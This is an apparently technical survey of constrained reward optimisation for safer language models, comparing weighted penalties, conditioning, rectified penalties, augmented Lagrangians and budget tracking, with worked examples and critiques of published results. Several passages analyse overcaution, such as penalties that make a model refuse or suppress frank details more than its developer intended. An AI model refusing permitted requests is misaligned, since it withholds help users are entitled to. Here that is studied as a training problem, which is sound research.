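The proof requires that the model can eventually reach any context from any other. Early word choices then lose their influence, and distant parts of a long output are nearly independent. The theorem does not cover a model that settles into one of two modes and never leaves it.

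### A cautious mode and a compliant mode

Suppose an output has n steps, each of which can be helpful or not and harmful or not. Before the first step, the reference model enters one of two modes with equal probability and stays in it for the whole output.

| Mode | Probability that a step is helpful | Probability that a step is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Compliant | 0.9 | 0.9 |

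Within a mode, the steps are independent of each other, and a step's helpfulness is independent of its harmfulness. The developer wants at least 50% of the steps in every output to be helpful and at most 30% to be harmful.

Let a be the helpful share of an output and b the harmful share. The two modes have the rate functions

$$I_{\text{caut}}(a,b)=k(a,0.2)+k(b,0.1),\qquad I_{\text{comp}}(a,b)=k(a,0.9)+k(b,0.9).$$

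To see an unusual pair of shares, it is enough that one mode produces it, and the mode that does so more easily accounts for nearly all such cases. The rate function of the whole model is therefore the smaller of the two:

$$I(a,b)=\min\{I_{\text{caut}}(a,b),\,I_{\text{comp}}(a,b)\}.$$

*Large Deviations for Exchangeable Random Vectors* (Dinwoodie and Zabell, 1992) proves this for mixtures in general and notes that the resulting rate functions are typically nonconvex. In the example, I is zero at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), the usual shares of the two modes, but about 0.81 halfway between them. I is therefore not convex, since a convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them.

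The cautious mode's harmful share of 0.1 already meets the developer's limit, so only its helpful share must be unusually high. Its lowest-rate allowed point is (0.5, 0.1), with a rate of k(0.5, 0.2) ≈ 0.223. The compliant mode is already helpful enough, but its harmful share must be unusually low. Its lowest-rate allowed point is (0.9, 0.3), with a rate of k(0.3, 0.9) ≈ 1.033. Because the cautious mode has the lower rate, conditioning long outputs on both limits selects that mode, with half of the steps helpful and a tenth harmful.

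This happens even in outputs of only ten steps, where the exact probability of meeting both limits is 3.2% in the cautious mode and about 0.0009% in the compliant mode. Outputs that meet both limits are therefore cautious in 99.97% of cases, and on average 52% of their steps are helpful and 9.6% are harmful.

### What the weights do instead

A penalised objective uses the tilt in (8), where r(y) is now the number of helpful steps and c(y) the number of harmful ones. Within a mode, each step gains or loses weight independently. Every step contributes a factor A to the total weight of the cautious mode and a factor B to that of the compliant mode:

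$$A=(0.8+0.2e^{\lambda_r})(0.9+0.1e^{-\lambda_c}),\qquad B=(0.1+0.9e^{\lambda_r})(0.1+0.9e^{-\lambda_c}).$$

The odds of the compliant mode are (B/A)ⁿ, so even a small difference between A and B decides the mode of a long output.

Conditioning kept harm at 10%, below the allowed 30%. The theory of average constraints gives a slack limit like this a weight of zero, so λ_c = 0. Making half of the steps helpful in the cautious mode requires λ_r = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With these weights, A is 1.6 and B is 3.7, so even for outputs of only ten steps, the tilted model is in the compliant mode 99.98% of the time. In that mode, 97% of its steps are helpful and 90% are harmful.

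To keep the model cautious at λ_r = ln 4, A must exceed B. Writing x for e^{−λ_c}, this requires

$$1.6\,(0.9+0.1x)\;>\;3.7\,(0.1+0.9x),$$

which gives x < 0.338 and λ_c > 1.09. The harm weight, however, acts inside the cautious mode too. At λ_c = 1.09 it lowers the harmful share there from 10% to 3.6%, and a heavier weight lowers it further. A harm limit with plenty of slack therefore needs a positive weight to keep the model out of the wrong mode, and that weight makes the right mode more cautious than the developer asked for. No pair of weights produces outputs that are 50% helpful and 10% harmful.

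Although 3.6% is safer than 10%, the tilted policy diverges further from the reference policy, by about 0.252 per step compared with 0.223 for the conditioned one. In practice, the suppressed steps might include warnings or frank details that a harm model scores as slightly harmful but the developer was willing to allow.

The distortion grows with the required helpfulness.

| Helpful share wanted in the cautious mode | Smallest harm weight that keeps the mode | Harmful share at that weight |
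|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | 6.6% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.09 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 1.34 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 1.77 | 1.9% |

Conditioning gives a harmful share of 10% in every row.

The example also doesn't depend on the modes being equally likely. If the reference model entered the compliant mode only once in a million outputs, a tilt with λ_r = ln 4 and no harm weight would still favour that mode after 17 steps, because its odds grow by a factor of 2.3 with each step. *Large Deviations for Mixtures* (Biggins, 2004) extends the theory to mixtures whose proportions change with n. A mode's starting probability would matter in the long run only if it shrank exponentially with output length.

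Best-of-N sampling would not help if it ranked outputs by the same weighted sum. With enough samples, some output close to (0.5, 0.1) would appear, but another would always score higher. The highest-scoring output would be a compliant one if harm had no weight, and otherwise either a compliant one or a cautious one with fewer harmful steps.

### The same problem in statistical mechanics

Physicists can describe a system of many particles by conditioning or by tilting. The microcanonical ensemble conditions on the system's energy. The canonical ensemble tilts instead, giving each configuration a weight that falls exponentially with its energy at a rate set by the temperature. Textbooks often treat the two as interchangeable for large systems.

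Ellis, Haven and Turkington, in *Large Deviation Principles and Complete Equivalence and Nonequivalence Results*, prove exactly when they are, for any number of constraints. They describe conditioning as a constrained minimisation and tilting as the unconstrained problem in which a multiplier replaces the constraint. Their results use the entropy, which is the rate function with its sign reversed. In terms of the rate function, what matters is whether some plane touches its graph at the required averages and lies on or below it everywhere else. There are three cases:

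- If a plane touches the graph only at that point, some tilt gives the same typical outputs as conditioning.
- If every such plane also touches the graph elsewhere, some tilt gives the typical outputs of conditioning, but others as well.
- If there is no such plane, no tilt has any typical output in common with conditioning.

Every case occurs in the two-mode example. At a helpful share of 50% and a harmful share of 3%, a plane touches the graph only once. At 50% and 3.6%, it also touches the graph at a second point, in the compliant mode. At 50% and 10%, the only candidate is the plane with the same slope as the cautious rate function, whose height is 0.223 + 1.386(a − 0.5). At the compliant mode's usual shares, this plane has a height of 0.78 while the rate function is zero, so the plane passes above the graph and no tilt reproduces the conditioned output.

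Ellis and colleagues show that the converse always holds, that is, every typical output of a tilt is also typical under conditioning on some set of averages. This is the counterpart of Everett's theorem about penalised optima.

Touchette generalises these results by observing that a tilt multiplies the reference probabilities of all outputs with the same totals by the same factor. One can therefore sample from the tilted policy in two stages, first drawing the totals and then drawing an output from the reference model conditioned on them. Changing λ_r and λ_c only changes how often each pair of totals occurs. At λ_r = ln 4 and λ_c = 0, the tilted policy can produce the outputs the developer wants, but the probability that a 100-step output is one of them is roughly e⁻⁸⁴.

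He also proves that the per-particle divergence of the conditioned distribution from the tilted one goes to zero if and only if the supporting line exists. For the tilt at λ_r = ln 4 and λ_c = 1.09, this divergence is about 0.04 per step, so it reaches about 4 over 100 steps and 40 over 1,000.

Touchette shows that where the supporting line is missing, the average energy jumps over the whole dent as the temperature changes. This jump is a first-order phase transition, like the boiling of water. Such dents occur only when interactions reach across the whole system. When forces are short-range, one can divide a large system into nearly independent parts, and the entropy is concave. Self-gravitating matter can't be divided this way and is the oldest known exception. The hidden mode likewise connects every step of an output with every other, however far apart they are.

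Dents are not rare in physics, and Ellis and colleagues list several models of turbulence that have them. In one, a model of flow over an uneven seabed with limits on both energy and circulation, the entropy is nonconcave on more than half of its domain. This shows that two constraints can produce large dents in models built for other purposes, though it is not evidence of how common dents are in language models.

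### Why this does not contradict the zero-gap theorem

If the limits apply to averages over outputs, the two-mode example satisfies every premise of the zero-gap theorem, so there is no duality gap and the best policy within the limits is a tilt. That tilt has λ_r ≈ 0.58 and λ_c ≈ 0.49, and at these values A and B are almost equal.

| Outputs under this tilt | Share of outputs | Helpful steps | Harmful steps |
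|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Compliant | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| Average | | 50% | 30% |

The averages meet both limits exactly, but hardly any single output does. The compliant outputs break the harm limit, and the cautious ones are not helpful enough. Constraining the averages also requires much less divergence from the reference, about 0.037 per step compared with 0.223 for conditioning, because the policy can use both modes in nearly their usual form. As with single responses, the loss comes from replacing a limit on every output with a limit on the average output.

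The weights also have to be very precise. With outputs of 1,000 steps, raising λ_c by about 0.012 reduces the share of compliant outputs from 99% to 1%. In a search over fixed weights, the average harm would jump from about 85% to 6%, which a developer could easily mistake for a duality gap.

The two figures for divergence also give very different estimates of how often the reference model meets both limits on its own. A standard bound on this probability uses only the total weights of the tilts. For an output of 100 steps, the bound is e^{−3.7}, or about 2.6%, while the true probability is about one in 93 billion. The bound is correct but nearly useless, because the total weights determine only the convex hull of the rate function. *An information-spectrum approach to large deviation theorems* makes the same objection to the usual formula for mixed sources, which always gives a convex function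 even though the true rates need not be convex.

A penalty can still enforce the limits if it is not a weighted sum of the two counts. For example, penalties that grow with the square of an average's distance from its target can restore the equivalence. Another option is to keep λ_r = ln 4 and add a fixed penalty for any output in which more than 30% of the steps are harmful. This leaves harmless and slightly harmful cautious outputs in their original proportions. With 100 steps, a fixed penalty of about 88 reduces the compliant share to 1%, and the typical output is then 50% helpful and 10% harmful. But such outputs are so rare under the reference model that sampling would hardly ever produce one at the start of training.

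### If the mode can change

The conclusion depends on the example's assumption that the model never leaves its mode. Suppose the mode instead switches after each step with a probability of one in a million. A single output can then meet both limits by spending about 70% of its steps in the cautious mode and the rest in the compliant one. The switch lowers the output's probability by a factor of a million, or e^{13.8}, but meeting the limits this way raises the exponent by about 0.187 per step. Beyond roughly 75 steps, an output that meets both limits is more likely to have switched modes than to have stayed in one.

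The conditioned output now meets its limits even though it contains a long passage in which 85% of the steps are harmful. Low harm in one part of the text offsets high harm in another, just as harmless prompts offset dangerous ones under a single average limit. A developer who objects to this needs a limit on each passage or each step.

In the limit of very long outputs, the dent disappears and tilting and conditioning agree again, as expected from the theorem of Balasundaram and Rameshwar for models that can move between all contexts. But at the weights in the last table, the tilted model switches modes only about once in a million steps, so an output of a few thousand steps almost always stays in one mode. At any length a developer is likely to use, tilting therefore still produces some outputs in one mode and some in the other, while conditioning produces outputs that each contain both.

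### From the model to real language models

The two-mode example is a model with invented numbers. Real language models have no labelled modes, their steps are not independent within a mode, and a refusal halfway through a transcript can change everything after it. Early text plausibly has a lasting effect, since a transformer conditions each token on the tokens before it, but this does not establish that the rate function has a dent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's results are theoretical, and Ellis and colleagues and Touchette write about physical systems, so none of them shows that a trained language model jumps in this way.

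A developer could look for the effect by training at several nearby harm weights and plotting the distribution of the harmful share across long outputs, instead of the overall average. If the model has persistent modes, the distribution should have two peaks near the critical weight, and raising the weight should move outputs from one peak to the other, with few in between. The peaks should also become sharper as the outputs get longer. Without persistent modes, there should be one peak that moves smoothly as the weight rises. A mixture of easy and dangerous prompts could also produce two peaks, so the developer would have to repeat the test with many outputs for the same prompt.

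## Penalties other than a fixed weighted sum

A fixed weighted sum penalizes every unit of cost at the same rate, even when a policy is within its limit. Other penalties are zero until the policy exceeds the limit, or apply a rate that rises with the excess. Some of them select policies that no fixed weight can select, such as hedging in the refuse–hedge–comply example. Which policy they select depends largely on whether the penalty applies to the average cost or to the cost of each response.

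### Charging only for excess average cost

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps the average constraint but charges only for breaking it. Its method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\{0,\;C(\pi)-d\} \tag{9}$$

with a fixed λ. The function max(0, ·) is called a rectifier.

In the refuse–hedge–comply example (rewards 0, 4 and 10, costs 0, 0.5 and 1, limit 0.5), refusing and hedging both respect the limit, so they keep their full rewards. Complying exceeds the limit by 0.5 and scores 10 − 0.5λ, so hedging scores highest for every λ above 12. A plain weight above 12 applies to the whole cost, so it penalizes hedging too and makes refusing score highest.

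On the graph of the achievable set, the straight line of the weighted sum becomes a bent one, flat up to the limit and rising with slope λ beyond it. For the line to rest on the best allowed policy, λ only has to satisfy

$$\lambda\;>\;\frac{v(e)-v(d)}{e-d}\qquad\text{for every } e>d,$$

because a policy with cost e then scores at most v(e) − λ(e − d), which is less than v(d). A penalty that gives the constrained optimum at a finite weight is called exact.

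If the model can choose at random, v is concave and any weight above the best multiplier λ\* is exact. In the example, λ\* is 10, and at any weight above 10 the coin flip between refusing and complying is the only optimum. The developer therefore needs only an upper bound on λ\*. If some policy π₀ has slack s > 0, weak duality gives λ\* ≤ (r_max − J(π₀))/s, where r_max is the highest reward. Refusing has a slack of 0.5 and a reward of 0, so any weight above 20 is certain to work.

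Without strict feasibility, there may be no such bound. In the partial-answer example with a limit of zero, v(d) = √d has infinite slope at d = 0, so no finite weight is exact.

### The CS-RLHF theorem

The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is weaker than an exactness result. It states that if rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the optimum of (9) exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, this requires a weight of at least 100, although 12 is enough to prevent any violation in the example above.

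The proof also requires non-negative rewards, which the theorem doesn't assume. Suppose refusing has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, complying has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15, and the limit is 0. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows λ = 10. Complying then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for refusing, but it exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than ε. The theorem also omits the KL term used in training. Comparing the penalised optimum with the constrained one fixes both problems and bounds the excess by (r_max − v(d))/λ.

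*Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that a Lagrangian approach cannot give such a guarantee, which is true for the reward but not for the violation. The same comparison bounds the violation for a fixed weighted sum, since slack only adds to the constrained optimum's score. The reward guarantee fails at λ = 20, where the weighted sum selects refusing, which earns 0, while (9) selects hedging, which earns 4.

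In practice the guarantee is of little use for the trained models. The listed settings have λ = 20 and appear to clip rewards at 50, which gives ε = 2.5, while the costs lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the listed limits of −0.4 and −0.5 are also impossible to meet, because the average cost can't be negative. The penalty would then always apply, and (9) would become an ordinary weighted sum. The minus sign is probably a convention carried over from *Safe RLHF*, with actual limits of 0.4 and 0.5.

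Equation (9) also does not protect individual responses, as the paper acknowledges. In the three-response example with costs of −2, −1 and 1, it gives the same policy as the average constraint at every λ above 0.868, with 58% of responses unsafe. CS-RLHF's cost model reduces this problem because its scores estimate the probability that a response is unsafe, so a very safe response scores close to 0 and cannot provide a large credit to offset unsafe ones.

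### A fixed penalty that switches on and off

During training, CS-RLHF compares the average cost of each minibatch with the limit. If the average exceeds the limit, it adds the cost gradient with weight λ; otherwise it ignores cost. Near the optimum, the cost steps must balance the reward gradient, so the penalty is active about a fraction λ\*/λ of the time. With λ\* = 10 and λ = 20, that is about half of the minibatches. Although λ is fixed, the effective weight on cost therefore switches between 0 and 20.

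The penalty also depends on batch size. With very large batches, the program penalises excess average cost, as in (9). With batches of one, it penalises every response whose cost exceeds the limit. The listed batch size is four responses per device, so the program may be stricter than its formula if it computes the average separately on each device.

The paper tests the objective and the cost model separately on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Human evaluators judged one response to each prompt.

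| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Adapted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Rectified, fixed λ | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adapted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified, fixed λ | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new objective alone adds 10.5 points of safety and the new cost model alone adds 14, but together they add 34.5. This is good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that the rectifier helps, because the new objective also replaces an adapted weight with a large fixed one, and no run used a fixed weight of 20 without the rectifier.

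In another experiment, with λ = 30, all responses fell within the safe region, but many were much less helpful. This fits the theory badly, because an exact penalty has the same optimum at every weight above the threshold, so raising λ further should not reduce helpfulness. Noisy minibatches could explain the result, since a larger weight makes every unnecessary penalty step larger.

### Charging for every unsafe response

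Peng and colleagues place the rectifier inside the expectation. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\max\{0,\,c(x,y)\}\big]. \tag{10}$$

The expectation is zero only if every response is safe, so slack on one response can no longer pay for harm in another. With unrestricted policies, the optimum is the tilt

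$$\pi_\lambda(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\max\{0,c(y)\}}{\beta}\Big).$$

Safe responses keep their relative probabilities, and the policy approaches the conditioned policy (5) as λ grows. This penalty resembles the one on unsafe responses in (6), except that it grows with severity. In the three-response example, the unsafe answer has a cost of 1, so the two penalties are equal and a weight of 6.9 reduces its probability to 1%. If its cost were 0.1, the same reduction would require a weight of 69.

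RePO starts with λ at 1 and repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the program scores the answers for reward and cost.
2. The program splits the batch into safe and unsafe responses according to the sign of the cost.
3. For safe responses, the PPO update uses only the reward. For unsafe ones, it uses the reward term minus λ times the cost term, divided by 1 + λ.
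4. The program adds α times the batch average of max(0, c) to λ, up to a cap.

The multiplier λ never falls. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B, with α = 0.1. The model's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and the average of max(0, c) is at least that large, so λ would reach the cap within about 23 updates if training did not reduce the violations.

The program departs from (10) in two ways, both because it divides only the terms for unsafe responses by 1 + λ. Their cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which can never exceed 1, and their reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 15 to 80 increases the cost weight only from 0.94 to 0.99 but cuts the reward weight from 1/16 to 1/81. A very large λ therefore almost removes the helpfulness of unsafe responses from the objective, but it cannot make the penalty for harm arbitrarily heavy, which the theory requires.

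The cost term also depends on the difference between a response's cost and the cost predicted by a second network, the cost critic. If the critic predicts a cost of 5 and an unsafe response has a cost of 2, the cost term makes that response more likely. If the critic predicts −10, a response with a cost of 0.1 gets a penalty as if it exceeded the limit by about 10. The larger penalty probably helps on prompts that usually get safe answers, where (10) would hardly penalize a slight violation.

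RePO's results are strong. Peng and colleagues compared it with *Safe RLHF* and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. They measured safety with the cost model and with GPT-4o as a judge.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
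| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The cost model's figures overstate the safety of both RePO and *Safe RLHF*, because the same model supplied the cost during training. GPT-4o's evaluation also used a different and probably harder mix of prompts, so the drop from 96% to 72% doesn't measure overfitting alone.

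Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with *Safe RLHF* as a test of the rectifier. For Alpaca-7B, they used a published *Safe RLHF* model rather than training their own. The Llama runs are a fairer test because both methods used a limit of zero and capped λ at 80, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times higher. The training curves support the rectifier more directly. Across five random seeds, about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end of training with the average constraint, compared with a few responses out of 128 with RePO.

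### Bending the supporting line into a parabola

The augmented Lagrangian, which Hestenes, Powell and Rockafellar developed around 1970, keeps a multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty. Write u = C(π) − d for the excess average cost. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and a penalty coefficient ρ > 0, the function to maximise is

$$J(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\{0,\lambda+\rho u\}^2-\lambda^2\Big].$$

The penalty equals λu + ρu²/2 when λ + ρu is positive. It is constant for policies with more slack than λ/ρ, so making them safer does not reduce it further.

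In the refuse–hedge–comply example at λ = 10, refusing and complying both have a plain Lagrangian value of 5, and hedging has a value of 4. The quadratic term subtracts ρ/8 from the first two, whose costs are 0.5 away from the limit, and nothing from hedging. (For ρ above 20, refusing has a value of 50/ρ instead, which is also below 4.) Hedging therefore has the highest value once ρ exceeds 8. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact, since at ρ = 16 hedging has the highest value for any λ between 8 and 12.

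On the graph, the supporting line has become a parabola that opens upwards, so it can reach down into the dent and touch hedging without cutting through the policies on either side. With several limits, the plane becomes a paraboloid. The proof that this closes the gap is short. If the curve

$$v(d)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\{0,\lambda+\rho(e-d)\}^2-\lambda^2\Big]$$

lies on or above v(e) at every cost e, then no policy has an augmented Lagrangian value above v(d). Rockafellar worked out this duality theory for non-convex problems in 1974. A dent of any finite depth is no obstacle, but a value function that rises vertically at the limit still is.

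The classical method of multipliers maximises over policies and then replaces λ by max(0, λ + ρu). Starting at λ = 0 with ρ = 20, the best response is to comply, with an excess of u = 0.5, so λ rises to 10. The best response is then to hedge, which has zero excess, so λ stays at 10 and the search ends. Plain updates alternated forever between refusing and complying.

If lotteries are allowed, the coin flip is optimal instead, because its average cost equals the limit and its value is 5. Both this method and (9) enforce the average constraint more reliably than a weighted sum does, but neither makes that constraint a better description of safety.

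### Damping the multiplier

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is that of a weighted sum with weight max(0, λ + ρu). A developer can therefore get the same effect by letting the weight respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated one. For a measured excess u_t, the damped update is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,u_t+\omega\,(u_t-u_{t-1})\big\}.$$

If the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and restrains the multiplier. Engineers call this rule PI control, for proportional and integral. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that it matches gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian with ρ = ω. This is because, apart from the cut-off at zero, the differences u_t − u_{t−1} cancel in pairs when the updates are added up, leaving an ordinary multiplier plus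 ωu_t and a constant.

This explains how Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine example, which minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε. At the right multiplier, the penalised loss has a maximum at the desired point, with a curvature of −1/√(1−ε²). Damping adds ω(1−ε²) to the curvature. The point becomes a minimum, and small enough steps converge to it, when

$$\omega\;>\;(1-\varepsilon^2)^{-3/2}.$$

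The threshold is about 2 at ε = 0.6 and 4.6 at ε = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used the equivalent of ω = 12, which was enough at every limit they tried and took at most 1,000 steps. The same formula gives a threshold of 12.1 at ε = 0.9, so ω = 12 would narrowly fail there.

Without damping, the iterates either oscillate or get stuck at an end of the interval. At x = π/2, the slope of sin x is zero, so raising the multiplier has no effect on x. At x = 0, the constraint has slack and the multiplier falls to zero, but the slope of cos x is also zero, so nothing moves x back towards the limit.

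The guarantee is local, so training must start close enough to a solution, which may not be the best one overall. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also limit the equivalence to one gradient step on the model per multiplier update, and they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly when training takes several policy steps between updates. The optimistic update that Li and colleagues tested on a language model has the same form with ω = η, which ties the damping strength to the step size.

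### A curved penalty for long outputs

A quadratic penalty also works for conditioning long outputs on several averages. In the two-mode example, conditioning gave cautious outputs with 50% helpful and 10% harmful steps, which no pair of fixed weights could reproduce.

Let a and b be the helpful and harmful shares of an output with n steps, and use the tilt

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(n\big[a\ln4-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\max\{0,\,b-0.3\}^2\big]\Big).$$

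In the cautious mode, typical outputs are far below the harm limit of 30%, so the penalty leaves them at 50% and 10%. In the compliant mode, the penalty either applies to the excess or forces the output to have an improbably low share of harmful steps. Comparing the two modes' rates shows that the cautious mode dominates long outputs once ρ exceeds about 19.4. At ρ = 40 and 100 steps, fewer than one output in a thousand is compliant.

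Costeniuc, Ellis, Touchette and Turkington call a tilt with an added function of the averages a generalised canonical ensemble. Its curved surface can touch the rate function inside a dent, just as the parabola can touch a dent in the achievable set. It is easier to use than the augmented Lagrangian in one respect. Because b is a property of a single output, the penalty is an ordinary score that existing training software can use unchanged.

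### Tracking the remaining budget

A system can also enforce a limit while it writes. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each output a safety budget d and add the amount left to the model's state. If the next token has safety cost c_t, the remaining budget changes according to

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d,$$

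where γ is a discount factor. Once z reaches zero, every continuation has an infinite task cost. With γ = 1 and a budget of 1, successive costs of 0.3 and 0.4 leave 0.3, and another cost of 0.5 would overspend it.

This limit applies to each output separately. The tally resets with each prompt, so harmless conversations cannot offset a harmful one, as they could with policies conditioned on a multiplier.

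Ji and colleagues prove that a policy with finite expected cost in the augmented problem is safe almost surely, that is, with probability one. The argument rests on several conditions:

- No token may have a negative cost. Otherwise a text could overspend and earn the budget back later, so checking the balance at every token would no longer be the same as limiting the total.
- The cost model must recognise harm in unfinished text.
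- A safe continuation must exist, and the search must find it.

When γ is below 1, later harm also counts for less. At γ = 0.99, harm at the hundredth token uses about 37% as much of the original budget as the same harm at the start.

Their practical system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It generates several partial continuations and chooses among them using the cost model or a small critic trained on the model's internal state. It reached a safety rate of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety. The theorem concerns policies that stay within the budget, so the 9% failure rate with Alpaca does not contradict it. But the failures show how far a limited search with learned scores can fall short of "almost surely", especially when the underlying model rarely produces safe text.

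### Switching and multiplying scores

Some released models were trained on rewards that combine safety and helpfulness without summing them. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with a reward that switched between a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. The reward came from the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness score.

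On untagged prompts, the switch approximates a per-response constraint, since safety above the threshold adds no reward. The approximation is loose, because a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 ranks below an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.14. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so training favours the safest response, as it would with a very large penalty weight. A careful answer therefore has no advantage over an equally safe refusal.

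OpenAI's safe-completions training (2025) multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. Dividing the rewards in the refuse–hedge–comply example by 10 gives h = 0, 0.4 and 1, and taking one minus the cost gives s = 1, 0.5 and 0. The products are 0, 0.2 and 0, so hedging scores highest. It also scores higher than the coin flip, whose average product is 0 because each response's scores are multiplied before averaging.

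If s is either 0 or 1, the product gives every unsafe response a reward of zero and every safe one its full helpfulness. This approximates the per-response constraint when β is small and a helpful safe response exists. If the only safe response is a bare refusal with h = 0, the refusal ties with every unsafe response. Intermediate safety scores weaken the approximation further. For example, if complying had s = 0.25, its product would be 0.25, which is higher than hedging's. The product discourages harm but sets no explicit limit on it that a developer could check.

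### Steep penalties, uncertain boundaries and refusals

Any of these penalties can be hard to train against when it is steep. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien confirm that stronger damping reduces oscillation but can make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. Training then needs small steps to stay stable, which makes progress slow in the flat directions. The augmented Lagrangian eases the problem because its multiplier supplies most of the pressure to satisfy the constraint, so ρ only has to be large enough to offset the nonconvexity that causes the duality gap. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier generally needs an ever larger coefficient to remove the last of the violation.

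Errors in the cost model matter more for a penalty that begins abruptly at zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the *Safe RLHF* cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. This result is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which a published *Safe RLHF* cost model rated 44% of Alpaca-7B's responses as safe. The two evaluations may have used different thresholds or scales.

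*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the cost model's errors to pairwise comparisons, which can push the cost of the worse of two safe responses above zero. Its example lets the number of comparisons grow faster than the number of safety labels, but in the actual loss, every comparison comes with a safety label for each response. When a safe response has a cost of zero, its label pushes the cost down with a gradient of magnitude 1/2, while comparison with a safer response pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude less than 1/2. A perfectly fitted model would therefore keep the cost below zero, so the errors more likely come from the data or imperfect training.

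RePO's objective is fairly tolerant of small errors in the estimated cost. A safe response with an estimated cost of 0.01 receives a penalty of only 0.01λ, whereas a penalty based on the sign of the cost would be the full λ. For the same reason, (10) is slow to remove responses that are only slightly unsafe.

A rectified penalty should cause fewer refusals than a heavy plain weight, since it doesn't reward a response for being safer than necessary. The evidence is limited but consistent with this. On the XSTest benchmark, human evaluators found that CS-RLHF correctly answered 225 of the 250 safe prompts and correctly refused 191 of the 200 unsafe ones, compared with 221 and 179 for *Safe RLHF*. Peng and colleagues chose their test prompts mainly for safety risks, so their results cannot show whether RePO refuses harmless requests more often.

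## What experiments on language models show about the gap

Dai and colleagues and three later papers report results from language models trained at several penalty weights. Coarse grids of weights, errors in estimating λ and incomplete training explain these results at least as well as a duality gap does. The results don't rule out a gap, because one could lie in a range of weights that nobody tried.

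### Seven fixed weights and one adapted weight

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the reward r − λc with λ fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100, and compared the results with a model for which λ was adjusted during training. Very high and very low fixed values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Moderate values balanced the two better, but not as well as adjusting λ during training.

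The grid is too coarse to show that the adapted run found a policy like hedging, which no fixed weight selects. Its seven weights span a factor of 10,000, so at least two neighbouring weights differ by a factor of 4.6 or more. Even a smaller step can change the result greatly. When Liu and colleagues raised λ from 0.4 to 1, the average cost fell from −0.58 to −9.47. Ramirez and colleagues' experiments outside language models also suggest that a coarse grid can miss usable weights. A grid of 20 weights skipped the 70% prediction target, while bisection nearly met the 50% sparsity target.

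The direction of the difference also counts against a gap. An unsupported policy such as hedging lies below the straight line between two policies that some weights select. If an adapted run lies above the line between its two neighbours on the grid, a gap cannot explain why. Either a weight between the two would also have done better than the line, or the fixed-weight runs stopped short of their optimum. So the more clearly an adapted multiplier beats the fixed weights, the less a duality gap has to do with it. (Strictly, this applies to the objective J, while Dai and colleagues compared helpfulness and harmlessness without the KL term.)

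The two kinds of run may also have had different objectives. In Dai and colleagues' implementation, the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, rises with λ. It may have stayed constant in the fixed-weight runs.

Finally, the adapted weight λ changes during training. The missing control is a new run with λ fixed at its final value. If that run produced the same policy, adapting λ would help only by finding the right weight.

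The best-known result of *Safe RLHF* is that the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds. This drop is weak evidence about how fixed and adapted weights compare, because Dai and colleagues also collected new preference data between rounds and used red-teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that still produce harmful responses. They also tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round. To isolate the effect of adapting the multiplier, they would have had to repeat all three rounds with a fixed weight.

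### Weights computed before training

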